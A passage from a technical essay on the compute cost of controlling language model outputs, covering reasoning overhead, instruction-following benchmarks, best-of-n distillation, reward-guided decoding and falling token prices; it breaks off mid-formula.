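If a model writes R reasoning tokens and A answer tokens, then k ≈ (R + A) / A, ignoring the prompt. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* shows a sample bill with 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning and 36 were the answer, so k is about 10. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs that used it, which corresponds to a k of about 19. The share is lower for agents, which use many of their tokens to call software tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that reasoning made up 46% to 68% of output for a Gemma model and 29% to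 41% for a Qwen model.

Because a model generates reasoning tokens one after another, 5,000 of them add almost two and a half minutes at 35 tokens per second. OpenAI hides reasoning tokens from API customers but bills them as output. It suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, because customers can be charged for a request that reaches its token limit before producing an answer.

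Customers control the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although not every model offers all of them. Anthropic calls its setting "soft guidance", and only a separate cap on total output is binding. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that reasoning on arithmetic problems was about as long at high effort as at low. Effort affects length more on some other tasks. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B conversations with several constraints, and its responses averaged 767 tokens at low effort and 4,088 at high.

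Reasoning is probably now the most common form of extra inference compute. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025, reasoning models handled over half of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That figure counts everything these models processed, not just their reasoning. Users of some models can adjust the amount of reasoning but can no longer turn it off. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests that set effort to "none".

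### The 2025 evidence against reasoning

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the MathIF benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It contains 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary school to competition level, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. The constraints cover length, wording (a required language or keyword), format (such as no commas or no capital letters) and fixed openings or endings.

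Of the 23 reasoning models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the best was Qwen3-14B, and it met every constraint on only 50.7% of problems. Size was a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 41.4%. Adding constraints also made the models less accurate at mathematics. The Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 71% to 54%.

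Low scores alone don't show that reasoning is to blame, so Fu and colleagues also varied its length. Each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model tried to stop reasoning, they appended the word "Wait", which made it continue. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as they raised the number of repetitions from two to eight. They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning with different limits on response length:

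| Training | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| Limit of 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The differences in compliance are small, and the table shows the effect of training, not of giving a trained model more time to reason.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared answers with and without reasoning more directly. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints often depend on one another. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the IFEval score of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench score of all of them. For two models, they also tested a counterpart with built-in reasoning. The table shows the percentage of constraints met:

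| Model | Type of reasoning | IFEval without | IFEval with | ComplexBench without | ComplexBench with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | prompted | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | prompted | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | built in | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | built in | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

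The large losses in this paper come from prompting ordinary chat models to reason. With built-in reasoning, the loss was at most 2 points, which is much less than the paper's headline suggests. That smaller loss is the relevant result for models people use now.

Models were far worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models to reason in a given language or format, or to a given length, and even the best model complied less than 25% of the time.

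### Does the model lose sight of the instruction?

Both studies suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. Fu and colleagues suggest this happens because longer reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

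Li and colleagues measured attention itself. As a model generates each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to one. Their measure is the average weight on the prompt tokens that state the constraints:

constraint attention = (1 / |C|) · Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

Here C is the set of constraint tokens and aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. In most cases, the model paid less attention to the constraint tokens while writing its answer if it had reasoned first. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the total weight is fixed and the reasoning tokens take a share of it. Better evidence linking the drop to worse answers comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the drop was larger on average when reasoning hurt the answer than when it helped.

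Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as reasoning grew longer, while Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the two. Difficulty may explain some of the fall, since harder problems probably lead to longer reasoning, and Fu and colleagues found that models also break more constraints on harder problems. The "Wait" experiment avoids this confound, but it used one small model and forced it to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

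Li and colleagues also read the outputs, and many failures looked like unwanted additions rather than forgotten instructions. Models included a helpful translation in an answer that had to be in one foreign language, or a comment in an answer that had to be only a quotation. Reasoning seems to have made these answers more thorough than the instructions allowed.

### Training a model to reason about the rules

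Rewarding a model only for correct mathematics doesn't teach it to use its reasoning on constraints. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, does this for written safety policies:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
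3. The developers fine-tune the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the grader judges to follow the policy.

Guan and colleagues reported that models trained this way resisted adversarial prompts better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Reasoning models trained with this method can still behave unsafely, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to their base models.

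This is good evidence that reasoning can improve control when a model is trained to reason about the rules. It is weaker evidence that having a given model reason for longer would help, because the training also changed the weights. The method saves some compute, since the policy no longer has to be in every prompt.

### What 2026 tests show

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights, which avoids the main flaw in comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1. Xu and colleagues made the same on-off comparison with a harder test, using conversations of four to ten user turns with one to three constraints from IFBench. The final reply has to meet every constraint. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes.

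| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| IFEval | Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| IFEval | Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| IFEval | Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| IFEval | Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| ComplexIF | Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| ComplexIF | Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| ComplexIF | GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% (low effort) | 23.1% (high effort) |
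| SyntaxBench, one worked example | Qwen3.6 27B | 89.9% | 81.9% |

The overall changes on IFEval are small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. On the Qwen3 models, reasoning switched 10% to 20% of prompts from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how they responded to reasoning. Compliance rose by 5.3 percentage points for constraints that require planning or counting across the whole answer, such as a word count or a number of highlighted sections. It fell by 8.5 points for those that require exact form throughout, such as no commas, all lowercase or a fixed closing phrase.

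Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split on Qwen3 is weak evidence. A better test applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. On all four, compliance with planning constraints rose by 11 to 20 points, and compliance with exact-form constraints fell by 5 to 10. Much of the exact-form loss seems to come from changes in the final answer's length, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When paired Qwen3 answers were similar in length, the loss was only about 2 points.

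These results partly conflict with the earlier study. Li and colleagues listed wrapping an answer in quotation marks as something reasoning helps with and word limits as something it harms, while Senthil Kumar found the reverse for both. Senthil Kumar's pass rates, measured with identical weights, are better evidence than Li and colleagues' reading of selected cases, but exactly which kinds of instructions reasoning helps or harms is still uncertain.

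The explanation based on distance also looks weaker. In ComplexIF, models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the latest one. In Senthil Kumar's data, when reasoning caused a model to break a planning constraint, a relevance score indicated that the reasoning text had usually discussed that constraint at more length or more directly than in successful cases. There were only 39 such failures, but they suggest that the model considered the rule and still failed to follow it.

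ComplexIF shows the clearest benefit from reasoning, but also a large increase in compute. Reasoning raised the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, so k is around 8 for the output. The 9-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 28.0%, compared with 22.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model without it, but needed about 2.7 times as many operations to generate its responses.

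Since a program can check these constraints, a developer could use the same compute to generate eight plain answers and return one that passes. If the larger model's 22.3% pass rate applied to every prompt, at least one of the eight would pass 87% of the time. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because prompts differ in difficulty. Xu and colleagues didn't make this comparison, though it would be useful.

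So the deficit seen in 2025 depends on the type of constraint and hasn't simply gone away with better training. ComplexIF uses newer models than Senthil Kumar did, but it also uses different constraints, many of which require counting or placing words at exact positions. Either difference could explain its gains. SyntaxBench suggests that newer training isn't enough, because Qwen3.6 27B still did worse with reasoning on tasks that leave no room for error. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with or without reasoning.

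These comparisons all use open-weight models, and the evidence for closed models is less direct. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with DeepSeek-R1, on questions where a practical constraint either applied or had been removed. With reasoning on, all four models tended to apply the constraint even when it had been removed, and answered at most 22% of those questions correctly. Raising the reasoning budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference.

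Higher effort settings help current models complete long tasks. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the step from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points. But finishing a data task depends mostly on capability, so these gains are only weak evidence that more effort would also keep the output to a required tone or format.

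### Reasoning only when it helps

If reasoning helps with some requests and hurts with others, a system could decide whether to reason on each one. Li and colleagues tried two ways to do this. In the first, the model reads the instruction and decides for itself. Models chose to reason in most cases where it helped, but also in many where it didn't. In the second, the decision is made by a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on cases where reasoning had helped or hurt the model answering the request.

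The classifier recovered much of the loss. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3% on IFEval when it always reasoned and 83.2% with the classifier. But it scored 85.6% when it never reasoned, which takes less compute than either. Of the 13 models with published IFEval scores for the classifier, only three did better with it than without reasoning. A classifier is more useful on harder instructions, such as those in ComplexBench, where the same Llama model scored 67.8% with the classifier and 66.8% without reasoning.

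Li and colleagues also had models review and revise their first answer, which takes a second run. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.6%, slightly above its score without reasoning. On ComplexBench, however, it lowered most models' scores.

Anthropic's current models determine for each request whether to reason and how much, and developers can shift the threshold through the effort setting or the prompt. Changing the main effort setting mid-conversation invalidates the prompt cache, so the model has to process the earlier text again. Adding a sentence to the latest message, such as a request to answer directly, avoids this.

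Choosing the right effort level for a task is still hard. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Models couldn't pick the right level from the task description. Starting low and raising the effort after a failure works only if something outside the model reports the failure.

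When a program can check the constraints, a system can try a plain answer first and reason only if the check fails. Qwen3-14B passed 76.5% of IFEval prompts without reasoning, and reasoning would have corrected its answers to another 4.8%, so this system would pass about 81%, more than either mode alone. If reasoning took eight times the compute of a plain answer, the system would average 1 + 0.235 · 8, or about 2.9 times the compute of a plain answer, instead of 8 times. On ComplexIF, where most plain answers fail, this approach would save very little compute.

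### Adjusting the reasoning as it runs

The methods above fix the amount of reasoning before it starts. *AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it during generation. At natural breaks, such as the end of a sentence, a small network uses signals from the decoding process to set the temperature and the total reasoning budget. The temperature, which controls how random the next tokens are, ranges from 0 to 1, and the budget ranges from 0 to 4,096 tokens. If the model has already used more than the new budget, it stops reasoning and starts its answer.

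To train the controller, Luo and colleagues generated 19,620 solutions to 981 problems with Qwen3-4B at various fixed settings, and scored each one by

correctness − λ · (token use compared with other solutions to the same problem)

where λ sets how much a saved token is worth. The controller learned to imitate the choices in high-scoring solutions. The language model's own weights stay the same, and the controller also worked on three other models without retraining.

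AutoCRAT used 14% to 53% fewer tokens than the recommended fixed temperature with no budget, depending on the model, and was slightly more accurate. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 71.2% to 73.2% while the average output fell from 1,941 tokens to 982. On three of the benchmarks, taking a majority vote among five full answers was about as accurate as AutoCRAT but used eight times as many tokens. Adjusting only the budget saved even more tokens but reduced accuracy, so adjusting temperature and budget together works better.

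The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and common-sense questions, and code, so it is unknown whether AutoCRAT improves control. Shorter reasoning might help a model meet exact-form constraints but make it worse at meeting those that need planning. Luo and colleagues warn that fluent but wrong reasoning can look confident, which leads the controller to end the reasoning too soon. Most customers of a closed model can't use AutoCRAT because it changes settings partway through an answer.

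## Can the same control be had with less compute?

Best-of-16 generates sixteen answers for every request and discards fifteen. A developer who always wants the same kind of answer could instead use distillation, which trains a model to produce directly what a procedure that uses more compute produced. Here, the model would learn to write the answer that best-of-16 would have selected, without generating the other fifteen. Other methods save compute at inference without changing the model's weights, for example by abandoning weak candidates before they are finished.

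### Training the model to write the winning answer

The simplest version generates n answers to each of many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring answer to each, and fine-tunes the model on those answers. This procedure was a key part of Meta's training of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out exactly what the trained model should imitate. Let q(y) be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than y. If the model rarely writes the same answer twice, then

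P(best-of-n returns y) ≈ n · p(y) · q(y)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. This is again the ideal distribution for soft control, with log q(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). The reward depends only on an answer's rank, and the logarithm penalises bad answers much more than it rewards very good ones.

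Fine-tuning on the best-of-n winners teaches the model to cover everything best-of-n might return, but its answers can become too varied. The opposite approach draws answers from the model during training and penalises those that best-of-n would rarely return, which can make its answers too uniform. Sessa and colleagues use an equal mix of the two. They also train in rounds to avoid large values of n. Taking the better of two answers from a model that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt at each training step, and Google used it to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models.

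On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher rewards for the same divergence from the original model than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four settings. That makes J-BOND a good training method, but it doesn't show that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of many from the original.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that it is as good, and that the kept answers contain D tokens in total. A plain answer takes 2N operations per token, so each kept token takes 2N · k to produce. Training on it takes about 6N more, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. The total is

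D · (2Nk + 6N) = 2N · D · (k + 3)

Afterwards, each token served to a user takes 2N operations instead of 2Nk, which saves 2N · (k − 1). Dividing the total by this saving gives the break-even point:

served tokens = D · (k + 3) / (k − 1)

The size of the model cancels out. The table uses D = 10 million, or 10,000 training answers of 1,000 tokens each:

| Overhead factor k | Tokens served before training pays off | Requests, at 1,000 tokens each |
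|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 410 million | 410,000 |
| 2 | 50 million | 50,000 |
| 4 | 23.3 million | 23,300 |
| 16 | 12.7 million | 12,700 |
| 64 | 10.6 million | 10,600 |

A service that gets a million requests a day reaches 50,000 requests in 72 minutes, while a tool that gets 100 a day takes 500 days.

The formula assumes one pass over the training data. Three passes would raise the break-even to 110 million tokens at k = 2 and 16.7 million at k = 16. The formula also leaves out the scorer, but including one would only lower the break-even, because it raises k. Failed training runs, testing and staff time would raise the break-even. Idle hardware would too, because a second parallel pass on a nearly empty machine adds only about 3% to the running cost, so removing it saves far less than the operation count implies.

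The assumption that training loses no control is harder to judge. Several results described above support it. GenARM's guidance during generation performed about as well as DPO, and in Chittepu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with a safety limit did better than choosing the best of 20 answers. But a distilled model also learns the scorer's mistakes, and it can't guarantee that an answer will pass a check. When a requirement can be checked, it makes sense to combine training with checking and redrawing. If training raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.9, redrawing until an answer passes takes 1.1 draws on average instead of 3.3.

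Using extra compute on each request is still the better choice when a requirement is rare, changes often or differs between users. Every new rule and every new base model needs new training data. At k = 2, a company that rewrites its rules weekly would have to serve more than 50 million tokens a week before retraining used less compute. For someone who reads twenty 1,000-token answers a day, a personal model would take almost seven years to save the compute spent training it at k = 2, or about 21 months at k = 16.

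### Scoring every next token in one call

For those cases, the guidance itself can use less compute. With ten candidates, ARGS and similar methods need eleven model runs for each token of the answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaRMA, a reward model that reads the text so far and scores every token in the vocabulary at once. Each token then takes one run of the language model and one of the reward model, however many candidates there are.

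GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but FaRMA's training is different. Half of it uses ordinary preference pairs. The other half enforces a consistency rule:

V(text so far) = the highest V(text so far + one more token)

If this holds at every step, an unfinished text gets the score of the best complete answer that could follow it. Controlled decoding instead estimates the average reward of the answers that are likely to follow. Rashid and colleagues give an example where these two scores rank openings differently. One opening leads half the time to an answer with a reward of 6 and half the time to one with −6, while another always leads to a reward of 4. Scoring by the best answer picks the first opening, but scoring by the average picks the second, because the first averages 0.

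The right way to score an opening depends on how strong the guidance is, although they treat the maximum as the principled choice. The ideal distribution multiplies an opening's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that follow it. With strong guidance (β = 1), this average is about 202 for the risky opening and 55 for the safe one. With weak guidance (β = 10), it is 1.19 for the risky opening and 1.49 for the safe one. The decoder should therefore choose the safe opening when guidance is weak, because it can't be relied on to reach the good ending.

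In the main test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. The reward model was the same size, and a separate reward model scored the summaries. PARGS is a version of ARGS whose reward model trains on unfinished texts. CARDS scores longer segments instead of single tokens.

| Method | Model runs per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | one per token | 2 | 0.98 |
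| Controlled decoding | 663 | 29 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 657 | 32 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 642 | 31 | 1.56 |
| CARDS | 338 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 5 | 2.05 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | one per token | 2 | 2.05 |
| DPO | one per token | 2 | 2.08 |

FaRMA was about six times as fast as ARGS, and its outputs received a higher reward. The standard errors are between 0.14 and 0.19, so its lead over CARDS is uncertain. Controlled decoding was slow in this comparison because the version tested scored each candidate separately. On a more varied set of requests with a 7-billion-parameter model, PARGS's outputs received a somewhat higher reward, but it took 50 minutes, compared with 11 for FaRMA.

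Guidance needs even less compute with a smaller reward model. Rashid later paired a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model with reward models of different sizes. With a reward model of the same size, the average reward rose from 1.18 to 1.80, and generating 50 replies took 5 minutes. With a 400-million-parameter reward model, the average reward rose to 1.49, half the gain, and generation took 2 minutes, about the same as with the chat model alone.

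Fine-tuned models still matched FaRMA's reward on the summaries while generating at ordinary speed, so FaRMA's advantage is faster training. On one graphics card, training took 82 minutes for FaRMA, 238 for PPO and 254 for DPO. FaRMA then takes about 3 minutes longer per 100 summaries, so on similar hardware DPO would make up for its slower training after roughly 6,000 summaries. FaRMA suits a requirement that will change before that many have been generated.

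### Dropping weak candidates early

Speculative Rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, starts generating far more answers than the graphics card has memory to finish. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers and the program drops the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue, with another cut each time the memory nearly fills, and the program returns the highest-scoring finished answer.

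This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 answers to a single prompt after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at the first check would have saved about 85% of the tokens, although they knew that cutoff only in hindsight. The reward model's task is easier in Speculative Rejection than in ARGS, because a good answer only has to score in the top half, and the fragments are longer than a few words.

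With Llama 3 8B as the language model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 graphics cards to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one. GPT-4 Turbo also compared the answers with those from best-of-120, the most that one card could generate at once. The table gives the win rates:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 120 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
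| Best of 960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best of 3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

The gain is smallest for the instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Its answers are shorter, so the memory fills less often and the program has fewer chances to drop answers. Part of the measured speed-up may also come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library.

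The reported saving is relative to best-of-n with thousands of answers. Speculative Rejection still keeps a whole GPU busy for about as long as best-of-120 does, so it uses far more compute than one plain answer. At n = 16, such a GPU's memory would never fill, so the method would drop nothing. A developer could instead use fixed checkpoints. Halving sixteen candidates after each quarter of the answer would generate 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 answers' worth of tokens. This would cut k from 16 to 7.5, not counting the scorer, but could drop a good answer that starts slowly.

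### Letting a small model write most of the answer

In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model rejects those that don't fit its own probabilities, so the large model runs faster without its output changing. This method adds no control, and it can reject a good draft because the large model would have phrased it differently.

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaces that test with a score from a reward model. The small model writes one step of a solution, and the reward model scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the step stays. Otherwise, the large model writes that step instead. On mathematics and science benchmarks, this method used up to 4.4 times fewer operations than the large model alone and was up to 3.5 points more accurate on average than ordinary speculative decoding.

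This is unusual among control methods because k can fall below 1. If the small model has m parameters, the reward model M and the large one N, and the large model rewrites a share ρ of the steps, then

k ≈ (m + M + ρN) / N

For example, k is 0.22 for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, a reward model with 7 billion and a large model with 70 billion that rewrites a tenth of the steps. If the large model has only 7 billion parameters, k is 1.3, because the reward model is as big as the large model whose use it is meant to reduce. The formula also leaves out the arithmetic the large model needs to read the accepted steps before it writes its own.

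The reward in these tests measured whether each step was sound. The same procedure could use a reward for tone or safety, but these benchmarks don't test such goals, and if the small model rarely wrote suitable steps, the large model would have to write most of the steps itself.

### Setting a budget for each request

Several methods from 2026 decide during generation whether more tokens are worthwhile. *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small policy to let a model continue reasoning only while the expected improvement outweighs the added token use. For agents that may attempt a task several times, *GainCtrl* (2026) similarly predicts how much the current attempt could still gain and stops when the prediction falls to a threshold. The developer chooses this threshold by replaying recorded attempts.

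*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested how much a perfect stopping rule could save by replaying finished reasoning with a rule that had access to the correct answer and stopped at the best moment. This rule saved 39% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. Rules without access to the answer did much worse. None of the 44 settings tested on the smaller model, or the 21 on the larger, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

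A loss of 0.9 points doesn't rule out early stopping, since it may be acceptable if stopping early saves a lot of compute. AutoCRAT did save tokens and gain a little accuracy, but it also changes the temperature, which affects what the model writes next. Replaying finished text can't test that effect.

DeepConf, a popular method for saving compute in repeated sampling, stops a chain of reasoning when the model's confidence in its own tokens drops. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on 500 mathematics problems with 16 chains each. The confidence score mostly measured how long a chain was, and once corrected for length, it was no better than chance at telling right chains from wrong ones. Stopping chains by confidence was no better than generating fewer of them. The test used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, but generating a smaller fixed number of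 chains is still a useful baseline for such methods, since it requires no extra machinery.

### A small guide that shortens reasoning

Token-level guidance normally adds to the compute bill. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, use it to reduce the bill by steering a reasoning model towards brevity. Their main test pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters. At every step of the reasoning, the small model reads the text so far twice. One copy has an instruction to go straight to the answer, and the other has an instruction to double-check every step. The decoder then computes

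new logits = large model's logits + α · (brief logits − verbose logits)

The small model only has to detect whether the next words are likely to start another round of checking, which doesn't require solving the problem. Before the large model has reached an answer, both copies predict that the working will continue, so the difference between their predictions is close to zero. Afterwards, the brief copy predicts that the reasoning will end, and the formula lowers the probability of words such as "But" and "Alternatively". The small model can't add any token that wasn't already among the large model's candidates, and it has no direct influence on the token that ends the reasoning.

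Two passes of a 0.6-billion-parameter model add about 4% to the operations of a 32-billion-parameter model. Across seven benchmarks, DoubtLess cut the reasoning tokens by 31%, so k for the reasoning was roughly 0.69 · 1.04, or 0.72. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points overall, a change small enough to be noise. On 14 problems run one at a time on one graphics card, the average time per problem was:

| Method | Seconds per problem |
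|---|---|
| Plain model | 156.2 |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 137.5 |
| DoubtLess | 119.4 |

The prompt achieved half of the saving in time without a second model, so it makes sense to try it first. But its effect depends on how well the model follows such requests. On two mathematics competitions, it removed 8% of EXAONE 4.0's reasoning and 14% of Granite 4.2's, while DoubtLess removed 25% and 40%.

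Luo and Chen checked that the direction of the push mattered by applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen tokens, which changed the length of the reasoning by only 1%. A stronger push shortened the reasoning further, but doubling α lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on one competition. A simpler method clearly did better in only one case, a coding agent. DoubtLess reduced the agent's reasoning by 20% and raised its pass rate by 2 points, whereas a rule that stopped the reasoning early reduced it by 41% and raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. Without either method, the agent had often used its whole budget on reasoning and written no program.

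DoubtLess can also add to the savings from training. On olympiad problems, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for brevity used less than half as many reasoning tokens as the original but was 6 points less accurate. Adding DoubtLess cut the trained version's tokens by another 42% and lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

All these benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, so the effect on control is unknown, as with AutoCRAT. DoubtLess also needs the large model's logits and a small model that divides text into the same tokens, so customers of closed models can't use it.

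### Did diffusion models become fast and keep their control?

Diffusion language models provide a historical test of whether control can be had with less compute, because their first prominent version offered fine control but used a great deal of it. A diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and refines many positions at once over a series of steps, rather than writing from left to right. Diffusion-LM, from 2022, represented unfinished text as continuous numbers, so a classifier could steer the whole passage towards a goal, such as a particular sentence structure, before any word was final. A controlled sample took about 600 model calls, and each call processed every position, so it required roughly 600 times the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size that writes each token once.

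Newer diffusion models work mostly with discrete tokens. LLaDA, an open 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, starts from masked positions and fills them in. Later versions work block by block. In *Metacognitive Decoding*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a LLaDA model to use software tools, then added a small controller. At each step, the controller selects which predicted tokens to accept and sets how far ahead the model computes. It can also fill in a whole recurring pattern at once, such as the fixed parts of a tool call.

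The table compares the same fine-tuned model with and without the controller. The first two tests measure whether the model calls tools correctly, and the other three consist of questions that require several searches.

| Test | Trillion operations, without | Trillion operations, with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Live | 32.5 | 18.5 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| BFCL Non-live | 19.3 | 12.5 | 63.6% | 65.5% |
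| HotpotQA | 175.0 | 131.9 | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 204.5 | 147.7 | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| MuSiQue | 197.4 | 142.8 | 20.7% | 20.3% |

The controller removed 25% to 43% of the operations with almost no loss of accuracy. The model with the controller used an average of 20.6% fewer operations than the alternative that used the fewest on each test. On BFCL Non-live, that alternative was LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer model that was much more accurate, at 79.4%. Compute use has fallen far more since LLaDA's early versions. Another LLaDA model, fine-tuned for tools but without the newer decoding methods, used 2,890 trillion operations per task on BFCL Live, about 156 times as many as the version with the controller.

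Diffusion models came to need much less compute, but Zhao and colleagues demonstrate a different kind of control from Diffusion-LM's. They fill in the fixed parts of a tool call, which saves compute because that text is predictable, much like skipping ahead in constrained decoding. Steering style or sentence structure with a classifier is harder in a model like LLaDA, because a masked position has no continuous value to adjust slightly. Their tests measure only task accuracy and operations, so they don't show that the kind of control that made Diffusion-LM compute-intensive now takes less compute.

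## Do falling token prices make the extra cost acceptable?

A developer who can't make a control method more efficient can wait for tokens to become cheaper. If prices keep falling, sixteen answers will one day cost as little as a single answer does now, even if the method itself never improves. The argument goes like this:

1. Tighter control is worth some amount of money on each request, and that amount stays roughly constant.
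2. A control method multiplies the cost of a request by the overhead factor k, which also stays constant.
3. The price of an answer of a given quality keeps falling.
4. The extra cost will therefore drop below the value of the extra control, and from then on the method is worth using.

The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2024) made this argument about agents, which call a model many times to produce a result, in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*. He calculated that the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 models had fallen from $36 to $4 per million tokens in 17 months, or about 79% a year. He advised developers to "design to where the technology is going" and suggested that an application slightly too expensive to run today might be worth deploying anyway. Appenzeller (2024), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar case in *Welcome to LLMflation*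 and compared the trend with Moore's law. Their reasoning applies to any use of extra tokens, though neither was writing about control methods.

Falling token prices can more than offset the extra cost of k = 16, as one of Ng's examples shows. In 2024, an assistant that used 100 tokens per second without a break cost $1.44 an hour at $4 per million tokens, and would have cost $23.04 an hour at k = 16. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, a small model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). With Ng's mix of 80% input and 20% output, the assistant would cost about $1.04 an hour on Luna at k = 16, less than the $1.44 it cost in 2024 at k = 1.

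### How long would a developer have to wait?

Write c for the cost of a plain answer and v for the value of the extra control on one request. The method is worth using once

(k − 1) · c < v

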